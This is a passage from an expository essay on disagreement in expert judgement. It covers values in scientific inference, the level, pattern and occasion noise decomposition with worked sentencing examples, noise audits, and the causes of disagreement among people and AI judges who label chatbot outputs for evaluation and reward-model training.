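The slides are good evidence that experts can disagree about what looks like raw data. They are weaker evidence that values caused the disagreement, because the groups may have defined a tumour differently or seen the tissue differently. But Douglas's main claim is about how scientists ought to reason. Douglas thinks it would be irresponsible for a pathologist who has to classify a doubtful slide to ignore the foreseeable consequences of each possible mistake. We expect people in other fields to consider such consequences too. Emergency departments accept many false alarms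 to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Douglas holds that evidence and values are different things, that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is, and that scientists are not free to believe whatever suits their values. A pathologist's concern for public health may affect how much evidence they need before calling a slide cancerous, but it is not evidence that the rat had cancer.

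### Reporting probabilities or hedged findings

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Jeffrey pointed out that one hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and that the consequences of error differ between them, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. If a laboratory reports a 20% chance of disease, both Ames and Boyd can use the figure. If it instead applies Boyd's threshold and reports "no disease", Ames will not treat a patient whom Ames would have treated if given the 20% figure.

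Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and has therefore judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be strong enough. Douglas agrees, and adds that a scientist who also estimates the uncertainty of that probability must make the same kind of value judgement about the new estimate.

A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a person can be 20% confident of something without accepting a second claim about how confident they are. Small errors in a probability may also make no difference. If the laboratory reports 20% when the evidence supports 23%, neither doctor's decision changes. But if it reports 9% when the evidence supports 12%, Ames will make the wrong decision.

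Douglas also has a practical objection, which is harder to answer. Scientists make many early choices without knowing how likely each is to introduce an error. For example, researchers who study the causes of disease often rely on death certificates. These are less reliable for some diseases, such as the rare cancer soft-tissue sarcoma, and nobody knows the error rate well. Better records are expensive or hard to find. The researchers cannot include an unknown error rate in a precise final probability. Scientists also cannot solve the problem by giving officials the raw data, since few officials could interpret, for instance, a set of world temperature records.

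In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended a reply that does not require precise probabilities. Scientists can *hedge* their findings, which means weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They might report a range, say only that something is possible, or state which assumptions a result depends on. In the dioxin case, they could have reported how many slides all the groups classified as cancerous and how many the groups disagreed about.

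Someone still has to decide when a hedged claim is certain enough to assert. Betz replies that some claims are so well established that people can rely on them whatever their values. The threshold formula gives this some support, because it implies that a scientist who is 99.9% sure of a claim should assert it unless wrongly asserting it would be more than 999 times as bad as wrongly withholding it.

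Hedging can also make a finding useless. If the laboratory reports only that the patient's chance of disease is between 5% and 60%, the range includes both doctors' thresholds, so it helps neither of them decide. Officials may treat a heavily hedged warning as a reason to do nothing. Jeffrey's and Betz's replies therefore work best when scientists can justify a probability or a fairly narrow range. Douglas's argument is stronger when scientists have to classify unclear data or choose an assumption without knowing how much it will affect the result.

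### Putnam's objection to a sharp divide

Rudner and Douglas argue that scientists need values to decide what to assert. The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further in his 2002 book *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*. He accepted that distinguishing facts from values can be useful, but denied that every statement is purely one or the other. His best-known example is the word "cruel". Someone who calls a teacher cruel both describes and condemns the teacher's behaviour, and a neutral description is hard to separate from the condemnation. The word "harmful" on a form for rating AI answers can work the same way.

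Putnam also argued that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence to choose between theories. These are not ethical values, so this argument alone gives no reason to think a ballistics expert's ratings depend on ethics.

Experts who estimated the probability of serious injury in Denver needed some idea of which injuries were serious, and that is partly a value judgement. Officials could make most of that judgement in advance by defining a serious injury as, for example, one that requires surgery. The experts could then estimate how often each type of bullet would cause such an injury. They might still disagree about which wounds require surgery, but they would know more about that than the officials.

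Putnam's other concern was that people use the distinction to avoid arguing about values. VirtualSalt's *A Summary Critique of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2021) quotes his observation that it is easier to dismiss a claim as "a matter of subjective preference" than to examine it. The Denver method could encourage this habit if everyone treated the officials' weights as fixed preferences. But colleagues can ask an official who puts 80% of the weight on stopping to give reasons. They may find that the official greatly overestimates how often suspects shoot back, in which case part of the dispute over weights was factual.

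### What an incomplete separation can still do

The experts' ratings may contain some value judgements, but the Denver method limits the experts' influence because it does not ask them which bullet is best overall. An expert could still exaggerate the ratings of a favourite bullet, but only by giving a misleading figure for a particular dimension, which other experts could check. Hiding the weights from the experts until they had finished rating would also help.

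Rudner still wanted scientists to be objective, and he thought this required them at least to be precise about the value judgements they were making. Hammond and Adelman met part of this requirement by using explicit weights for each consequence. When people at the hearings simply called one bullet better, nobody could tell what weights they were using.

Officials can also check whether value judgements hidden in the ratings would change the result. Suppose the experts in the invented example gave Q the benefit of the doubt, and each of its ratings of 60 might be 10 points too high. With equal weights, Q would score 50 and still beat P, which scores 47. If the ratings might be 15 points too high, Q could score only 45 and lose, so the officials would need to ask how the experts decided the doubtful cases.

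This check would not reveal a concern that the list of dimensions leaves out. Hammond and Adelman took the dimensions from the policymakers' point of view. Members of the minority groups that opposed the new bullets might also have wanted to consider the effect on their trust in the police.

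## Measuring how much each source contributes

Several of these causes usually operate at once. If a chief judge finds that colleagues give different sentences for the same crime, a list of their sentences can show whether some judges are harsher than others in general, whether they react differently to particular cases and, if they sentence the same cases twice, whether they agree with themselves. The list cannot directly show which causes matter most. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, explains how to measure these three kinds of difference.

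Together these make up system noise, which they define in a passage quoted by Econlib as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical". *Level noise* is the variation in how severe judges are on average. *Pattern noise* is the variation that remains, as when one judge is especially hard on fraud and another on repeat offenders. Part of it is stable, because those judges would react in the same way next month. The rest is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness. Each kind of noise is a standard deviation, so its square is a variance, and the variances add up:

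system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

### A worked example

Suppose two judges each sentence the same two offenders, with these results in years.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge B | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Case average | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

In case 1, both sentences are 2 years from the case average, so the variance is 2² = 4. In case 2, both are 1 year from the average, so the variance is 1. The mean of the two variances, 2.5, is the system noise squared.

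A's average is 1.5 years below the overall average of 5.5, and B's is 1.5 years above it. Level noise squared is therefore 1.5² = 2.25. If the judges differed only in level, A would have given 2.5 and 5.5 years, and B 5.5 and 8.5. Each actual sentence is half a year away from these figures, so pattern noise squared is 0.5² = 0.25. Level accounts for 90% of the noise. (These variances treat A and B as the whole court. Someone using them as a sample of a larger court would divide by one less than the number of judges, which would double the total to 5.)

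Pattern noise can arise even when judges rank cases the same way. Both judges here think case 2 is worse than case 1, but A thinks it deserves 4 more years and B thinks it deserves 2 more.

This table doesn't show whether the 0.25 is stable. Here are two possible results if the judges sentenced the same offenders again after forgetting their first answers.

| | First round | Second round, if the pattern is stable | Second round, if it is not |
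|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 | 3 and 5 |
| Judge B | 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 5 and 9 |

If the judges repeat their first-round sentences, all of the 0.25 is stable pattern noise. In the last column, the first round is the same, but A's two sentences for case 1 average 2.5, and the other averages are 5.5, 5.5 and 8.5. A difference in level alone would produce these averages, so all of the 0.25 is occasion noise.

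A second round can also change the estimate of level noise. If B was in a bad mood throughout the first round, every sentence B gave would be too long, and B would look like a harsh judge. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) found signs of a similar effect when an AI model scored the same slide decks twice. Scores from the same session seemed to shift up or down together. The evidence is tentative because it comes from only two repeat rounds, but it suggests that researchers should spread each judge's cases over several sessions.

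### Federal judges and 16 invented offenders

One of the book's main examples is *Sentence Decisionmaking*, a study by Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981). In late 1979, interviewers visited 264 US federal judges and asked them to sentence the same 16 invented offenders. Each case listed seven facts: whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud, the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether the offender had pleaded guilty, the amount of money involved, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. The researchers used only extreme values, such as no arrests or twelve arrests with four convictions, and balanced them across the cases.

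The judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine however they liked. They had to state the time the offender should actually serve, so different guesses about early release should not have affected their answers. The table shows how much of the variation in 208 judges' sentences came from each source.

| | Facts of the case | Judge's average | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison time | 45% | 21% | 34% |
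| Supervised time | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The middle column shows level noise, the variation between judges' average sentences. The average prison sentence was seven years, and the published sums of squares imply that the judges' individual averages had a standard deviation of about 2.7 years. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* reports that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

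The last column is mostly pattern noise, but it also includes the effects of combinations of facts that influence all judges alike. For example, pleading guilty shortened the average sentence for accomplices but not for ringleaders. For prison time, 22.8 of the 34 percentage points came from judges reacting differently to single facts. About half of that (11.7 points) came from the type of crime, because some judges saw a much bigger difference between robbery and fraud than others did.

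In Hammond's terms, a judge's overall severity corresponds to the constant in the fitted policy, and a judge's particular reaction to one fact corresponds to a cue weight. Differences in weight therefore affected prison time about as much as differences in overall severity.

Clancy and colleagues interviewed each judge only once, so they could not separate stable patterns from occasion noise, the variation in the same judge's decisions from one occasion to another. They thought their estimate of disagreement was too low because it left out this variation. But a judge's mood during the interview would have affected the answers, so the figures already include some occasion noise.

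The percentages also depend on the cases. If all 16 offenders had been bank robbers with similar records, the facts would have explained much less of the variation and the judges more, even if no judge had changed their approach to sentencing. Real cases contain more than seven facts, and Clancy and colleagues acknowledged that extra information might have reduced the disagreement.

Court records show that judges differ in practice too. In 2021 TRAC, a research group that compiles US court data, compared the median sentences of judges within each of 159 federal courthouses. The medians differed by 16 months or more in half of the courthouses, by more than 60 months in five, and not at all in seven. These figures reflect level noise, but also any differences in the cases each judge received. They cannot reveal pattern noise, because two judges with the same median may treat the same offender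 very differently.

### Noise audits

Organisations can run a similar experiment, called a *noise audit*, on their own staff. In *Noise*, a 2016 article that preceded the book, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues described audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other each spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of the files. To stop participants comparing answers, everyone worked on the same day and nobody knew the study was about reliability.

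The researchers then calculated a *noise index*, the difference between two people's figures as a percentage of their average. If one employee says $600 and another $1,000, the difference is $400 and the average is $800, so the index is 50%. Executives had expected 5% to 10%. The average over all pairs and cases was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Employees with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone else.

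The book reports an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters independently set premiums for the same customers. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between two underwriters was 55%, and between two claims adjusters it was 43%. When researchers asked 828 executives what difference they would expect in such a firm, the typical answer was 10%. The Critic's *The unheard lessons of howling feedback* (2022) illustrates the 55% difference with one underwriter quoting $9,500 and another $16,700. These errors do not cancel out, because the company loses customers when a premium is too high and pays out more than it planned when a premium is too low.

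An audit like this measures total noise well but is a poor way to estimate how much each source contributes. Someone who sets a value on only two files may have a high average because both happened to contain something that worried him, and he would then look like a generally cautious employee. Separating the sources requires each person to judge more cases, and at least some of them more than once.

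In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) searched the medical literature and found 14 relevant studies, none of which used the book's concept of noise. They classified eight as showing level noise and seven as showing pattern noise. These counts are weak evidence of which kind of noise is larger. The classification is also doubtful because the review sometimes treats pattern noise as one doctor's variation over time, which is occasion noise and only part of pattern noise.

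One study in the review shows why repeated judgements matter. Rutkow and colleagues asked surgeons twice whether they would operate in 19 test cases. At least 20% of the answers changed in 12 of the cases, and more than 90% of the surgeons agreed with one another in only five. Some of the disagreement between surgeons must therefore have come from inconsistency in individual surgeons' answers.

*Better Deck or Different Judge?* applies the same check to an AI judge. The model's two sets of scores for unchanged slide decks had an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, of 0.77 in one round and 0.78 in another. Because there were so few decks, the true values could be as low as 0.31 and 0.44. By the study's estimate, noise alone could make two scores for the same deck differ by about 8 points, so a smaller improvement may not be real.

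### From statistical parts to causes

Each part of the decomposition can have several causes, and telling them apart takes further evidence.

| Part | Possible causes | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Different use of the scale, different value thresholds, different prior beliefs | Reference cases, and separate questions about facts and values |
| Stable pattern noise | Different weights, function forms, combination rules, mental models or problem definitions | Fitted policies, cases that change one cue at a time, and questions about what the judge was trying to decide |
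| Occasion noise | Inconsistent use of one's own policy | Repeated cases in different sessions |

Judge B, who gave 6 and 8 years, may think both crimes were more serious than A does. B may instead agree with A about the crimes but consider a year in prison a milder punishment. Or B may believe that offenders like these are more likely to commit further crimes. All three explanations predict the same sentences, so level noise is 2.25 whichever is true. The chief judge would need to discuss values under one explanation and look up reoffending rates under another.

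Differences in scale use can also produce pattern noise. B's sentences equal 5 years plus half of A's, so all of the 2.5 could arise even if A and B rank crimes the same way but start their scales at different points and use different steps. Two cases cannot test this, because a straight line fits any two points. With twenty cases, a researcher could check whether a line still fits.

The results also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose one judge gives sentences of 2 and 6 years in two cases, and another gives twice as much, 4 and 12. Measured in years, the system noise squared is 5, of which 4 comes from level noise and 1 from pattern noise. But if the researcher first takes logarithms, so that equal ratios count as equal differences, the second judge is higher by the same amount in both cases and the pattern noise disappears.

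A researcher can remove differences in scale use by standardising each person's judgements, using that person's own average and spread. This makes sense if the numbers are only labels, as when one teacher's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's 8, but not for prison sentences, because the offender serves the extra years whatever the judge meant by them. Standardising would also remove real differences in values.

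Clancy and colleagues tried to separate scale use from severity. They asked judges to rate nine combinations of prison, supervision and fine from extremely lenient to extremely severe, and used the ratings to score every sentence by the judge's own standard. On this measure, differences in judges' perceptions of severity accounted for 39% of the variation, and a general tendency to be harsh or lenient accounted for 16%. The 39% is hard to interpret because the method itself creates some of this variation. Each judge had a different standard, so two judges who imposed identical sentences would receive different scores.

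Their direct questions are more useful. After sentencing, the judges named the main purpose of four of their sentences, and in most cases there was no purpose that a majority agreed on. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give more prison time than those who hoped for rehabilitation. This looks like a difference in how the judges defined the problem, although they may have chosen a purpose afterwards to justify the sentence.

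Among 116 judges, attitudes and region together accounted for about 40% of the variation in average prison time. Conservatives, southerners and judges who put more importance on keeping offenders locked up gave longer sentences. The researchers selected these predictors from a longer list, which tends to exaggerate how much they explain. The result still suggests that values contributed to level noise, which the decomposition alone could not have shown.

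The trucking agency mentioned earlier combined both steps. Doherty and colleagues point out that it began with something very like a noise audit. The investigators learned from the audit how far apart their judgements were, and their fitted weights gave them something specific to discuss.

### Whether the differences are errors

Doherty and colleagues welcomed the book but objected to its language. What Kahneman and his co-authors call stable pattern noise comes from people's judgement policies, which reflect their goals, values, training and experience. Doherty and colleagues think differences between these policies deserve careful examination because they often reflect "honest differences of opinion". Calling them noise assumes that there is one right answer and that people are missing it.

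But they go too far in equating a judgement policy with stable pattern noise. If every judge followed the same policy, there would be no pattern noise. Stable pattern noise is only the part of each judge's policy that differs from the average policy, after allowing for differences in the judges' average judgements.

Kahneman (2022) made a similar correction in his reply, writing that pattern noise is "part of what you call policy". He defended the word "unwanted" by limiting it to the systems the book is about, in which individuals speak for an organisation that expects them to "speak in a single voice". He also regretted leaving out Hammond's tradition. He had spent months on a chapter about the lens model before deciding that it needed too much explanation for general readers. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review essay, mentions other complaints that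 the book omitted earlier scholarship and made statistical mistakes.

Kahneman's reply works well for the insurance company. The customer is buying from the company, so the price should not vary by thousands of dollars depending on which underwriter opens the file. The Critic notes that the book makes no such claim about markets, where traders are supposed to disagree.

In courts, it is harder to say whether variation between judges is unwanted. Kahneman said in a 2022 interview with Issues in Science and Technology that judges find the idea of uniformity threatening because of a tradition in which justice is whatever an experienced and ethical person decides with full knowledge of the circumstances. A defendant can reasonably answer that two people who did the same thing should not serve different terms just because they had different judges. But if the law does not specify whether prison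 is mainly for deterrence or rehabilitation, judges have no shared purpose to apply. Until someone chooses one, calling the variation in their sentences "unwanted" only expresses the view of those who want uniformity.

The reply also does not settle how much variation is too much. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments* accepted that the 50% variation among insurers was excessive but considered 10% tolerable. It also objected to the suggestion that everyone should reach roughly the same decision.

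*Noise in Cognition* (2024) proposes that some occasion noise is part of how intelligence works, because the brain handles uncertainty by sampling possible explanations at random. If this is right, telling people to be more consistent may achieve little. But it would not justify letting prison sentences vary at random, and a court could still reduce that variation by having several judges consider the case.

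### What averaging removes

Where there is a true answer, noise and bias both contribute to error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here *bias* is the average error over all judges. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman called this equation trivial but extremely important, because it gives noise the same weight as bias. Averaging the independent judgements of *n* people divides noise² by *n* and leaves bias² unchanged.

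It matters whose judgements go into the average. Suppose a group of forecasters has a bias of 2, and its level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise have variances of 4, 3 and 2.

| Forecast | Bias² | Level | Stable pattern | Occasion | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| One person, average of nine attempts | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
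| Nine people, once each | 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 |

Averaging nine answers from one person removes most of the occasion noise, but that person's level and stable habits affect every answer. Averaging one answer from each of nine people reduces all three kinds of noise. Neither method reduces bias, so if every forecaster relies on the same faulty instrument, averaging even a thousand forecasts won't remove the error it causes.

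The last row also assumes that the nine people make their errors independently. If they talk first, one person's mistake can spread. When their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging leaves

noise² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*).

If the nine forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the noise variance of their average is 3.4 instead of 1, and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 2.7. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) also reports that information from other people can make individual errors correlated. Groups therefore benefit from collecting everyone's judgement before the discussion starts.

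In Roose and Doherty's study of insurance managers, an equation fitted to the average of all 16 managers' judgements predicted that average on new files with a correlation of 0.74, which was higher than for any single manager. Averaging had removed some of the inconsistency that made each manager hard to predict. This does not show that the average was more accurate, because averaging would not remove an error that all the managers shared, such as overvaluing the same cue.

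Averaging is harder to justify when people disagree about values, because the result can depend on which measure of their values we average. Ames's and Boyd's thresholds for treating a patient, 10% and 50%, average 30%, so a patient with a 20% chance of disease would go untreated. But Ames considers a missed disease 9 times as bad as a needless treatment, while Boyd considers them equally bad, and we could average these ratios (9 and 1) to get 5. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%, and the same patient would be treated.

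## Why people label the same AI output differently

Developers of AI systems often have to combine several people's conflicting judgements. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the new arthritis painkiller is safe for an 82-year-old relative, and its developer hires Ames and Boyd to rate the answer. The developer may ask them whether the answer is correct, whether it could cause harm, or whether they prefer it to another chatbot's answer. Each response is a *label*.

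All three kinds of label are used in tests that compare AI systems, and preference labels are also used in training. Raters choose between pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Several people usually label each item under the same written instructions, and the developer treats the majority's answer as correct. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked at the individual labels in two large datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness. The raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.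 The original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so its users could not see the full extent of the disagreement.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a review of more than 110 works on labelling disagreement, sorts its causes into three groups. Data factors lie in the item itself, such as an ambiguous sentence or missing context. Task factors include the instructions, the rating scale and the design of the screen. Annotator factors are the values, experience, habits and mistakes of the people labelling. The groups interact, because a text that is clear under one set of instructions can be ambiguous under another. Xu and Jurgens found that most methods for modelling disagreement represent differences between annotators and neglect the data and the task. Their taxonomy does not measure how much each cause contributes, but experiments have tested some of the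 causes separately.

### The question in the instructions

The best experiment on labelling instructions is in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
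|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It is low in the top row because people who labelled posts at random, in the same overall proportions, would already have agreed about 67% of the time.

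People asked to apply only a short definition of hate speech disagreed as much as people asked for their own opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Agreement rose only when raters had detailed guidelines. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so this is strong evidence that the guidelines caused the increase, at least for these posts. Higher agreement does not show that the guidelines defined hate speech well, because 20 people can consistently apply a poor definition.

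Röttger and colleagues concluded that anyone who builds a dataset should decide in advance what it is for. Someone who wants to know what people find hateful should ask raters for their personal judgement and keep every label. A company that wants to enforce one policy should write it down and treat disagreement as a sign that a rater has misapplied the policy or that the policy is unclear. A dataset whose creators have not decided serves neither purpose. Detailed guidelines take a lot of work to write, however. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

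*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters normally record a label but not the guideline behind it, and proposes recording both. When only the label is recorded, two raters who call a post hateful under different guidelines appear to agree.

Ratings of AI answers often rely on words as open to interpretation as "hateful". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. This is a difference in problem definition, and the remedy is to rewrite the question.

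The user's request can be unclear too. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other imitated its command prompt. Raters who preferred different answers may have had different ideas of what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in about a fifth of the disagreements they examined.

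### Judging facts and judging violations

Content rules often depend on facts, such as whether a comment contains obscene language. A developer might therefore ask raters only about the facts and let software apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this produces the same verdicts as asking people directly whether an item breaks the rule.

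The researchers invented a dress code, a school-meal policy, a policy on dogs in flats and a set of guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people said which of the features each item had, without seeing the rule. If a person reported at least one feature, the researchers counted that person's answer as a violation. Another 20 people saw the rule and judged whether the item violated it.

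The people who judged violations directly were more lenient. On average, the share who found a violation was lower by under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. It remained when they described the setting to the people who judged the features, so imagining an office probably doesn't explain why people who saw the dress code judged "high skin exposure" differently. The gap also didn't change significantly when the researchers asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated the rule, or when they asked about the features before the violation.

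They suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. The decision threshold from the treatment example could explain how. A rater who thinks there is a 60% chance that a skirt counts as too short will report a violation if the threshold is 50%. If the rater thinks wrongly accusing the wearer is twice as bad as wrongly excusing her, the threshold rises to 67% and the rater will not report a violation.

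Some of the gap may have a simpler cause. If any one of three features counts as a violation, a single doubtful "yes" is enough to produce one. If a rater had an independent 10% chance of reporting each feature in a borderline photograph, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Someone who judges the photograph as a whole may not add up small doubts in this way. This effect cannot easily explain why people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging violations. However, they named those features as reasons for a verdict, which may have made them more selective.

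The researchers then trained AI models on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted people's direct judgements. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. These models were small by current standards, so the size of the loss may not carry over to larger ones. The test also assumes that direct judgements are the right target. A school that wanted its sugar limit applied strictly might prefer the factual labels.

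### Different weights on the qualities of an answer

Raters who give preference labels decide for themselves how much each quality matters. Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each collection to find out why raters disagree, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each collection. The table gives the percentage of disagreements to which they assigned each of the most common causes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes.

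| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53. The difference in length was obvious, so raters who chose differently probably valued length differently. They may also have differed in how their preference changed as answers got longer. For example, one rater might always welcome more detail, while another likes it only up to a point.

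Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreements between raters come from their preferences, not mistakes. Their classification makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers. They didn't ask the raters for their reasons or estimate from their choices how much weight they gave to different qualities. For example, a rater who picked the longer answer about necklaces might have liked its tone rather than its length. The three classifiers also agreed only moderately about which causes were present (a kappa of just under 0.6).

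Raters may see the same qualities in an answer but value them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare pairs of answers overall and on single qualities, such as which answer was more specific. On 21 pairs where AI judges had disagreed, two people chose the same overall winner 57.6% of the time on average, but agreed on the single qualities 92.8% of the time. They mostly saw the same differences between the answers and still chose different winners. However, the researchers hand-picked the pairs, and some of the qualities were easy to compare.

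Most of the study used AI models as judges. Twenty-one models compared up to 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities. When two models chose different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to each model's choices. Each model's weights were similar across different halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91, but the average correlation between different models' weights was 0.61. This is strong evidence that these AI judges consistently weight the qualities differently from one another. But models that chose different winners agreed much less often about factual accuracy (64%) and the correctness of the final answer (66%), so weights do not explain all their disagreements.

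Seven students disagreed even more in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). They chose the better story in each of 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, both overall and on five qualities such as empathy and narrative complexity. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In every pair, one story came from an AI model trained to reason at length before answering. One student preferred that model's story 80% of the time and another 37%.

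The study suggests that the students weighted the five qualities differently. That may be part of the explanation, but they also disagreed about the qualities themselves. Sixty choices is a small number for estimating five weights, particularly if the qualities overlap.

No labelling experiment seems to have tested whether raters combine qualities by different rules. For example, one rater might reject any answer that contains a false statement, while another lets a clear explanation make up for a small mistake. Cao and colleagues found that when two AI judges agreed on at least 20 qualities and disagreed on none, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. The judges could have given the qualities different weights or combined them by different rules. A study could distinguish these explanations by adding the same false sentence to good and bad answers and comparing its effect.

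### Different readings of the same text

People may also disagree because they understand the words differently. Much of the research on this uses *natural language inference*, a task in which raters see two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an ambiguous sentence that could appear in such a task, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". A rater asked whether it follows that a bird can talk would probably say yes, but a very literal reader could object that "that can talk" may describe the cage.

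Early datasets usually kept only the majority's answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski challenged this practice in 2019, and Xu and Jurgens cite them for the view that disagreement between labellers often reflects ambiguity that more careful labelling would not remove. Researchers then began to study people's reasons as well as their labels, including Jiang and de Marneffe in 2022 and Chen, Hong and colleagues in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026). Chen and colleagues point out that two people can notice the same overlap in wording between two sentences and treat it differently. One decides from the overlap that the second sentence follows from the first, while the other answers "neither" because the second sentence adds a detail the first does not support.

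Raters' explanations can reveal small differences in interpretation that their labels hide. For *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues, 2026), Czech speakers identified the earlier expression that a highlighted word referred to and explained their choice. In a car review, one person thought "the vehicle" meant the kind of car under discussion, and another thought it meant the particular car the journalist had driven. All three raters chose the same expression in 49% of 1,024 passages. They agreed more often on passages where five AI models had agreed (66%) than on the others (39%), which suggests that some passages are hard for both people and AI models.

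But people can disagree about a text that isn't ambiguous. Nedoluzhko and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis by Poesio and colleagues of an English collection of 108,000 expressions, each with about 20 judgements. Experts who examined a sample found that only about 9% of the expressions were genuinely ambiguous. They attributed the other disagreements to raters' errors and to the limits of the labelling scheme and the software.

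Some readings depend on background knowledge. Members of a community may know that a phrase is a joke or a greeting, and so understand the writer differently from outsiders. Xu and Jurgens report that people from the communities concerned labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that raters who are not Black are more likely to label African American English as toxic. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that prompts aimed at this bias reduced it but did not remove it.

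### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters would still disagree somewhat even if they shared every opinion, because the same person can judge the same item differently at different times. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

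Suppose that for every pair, a rater has an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer, and each choice is independent. The probability that the rater makes the same choice twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two raters with identical leanings would also agree only 68% of the time, and all of their disagreement would be false disagreement in Hammond and Grassia's sense. The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten people.

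Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing collections of ratings from 0 to 100. One person had rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person rated the harmfulness of two requests for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The requests meant almost the same thing, but the person gave one 100 and the other 0. Across the pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

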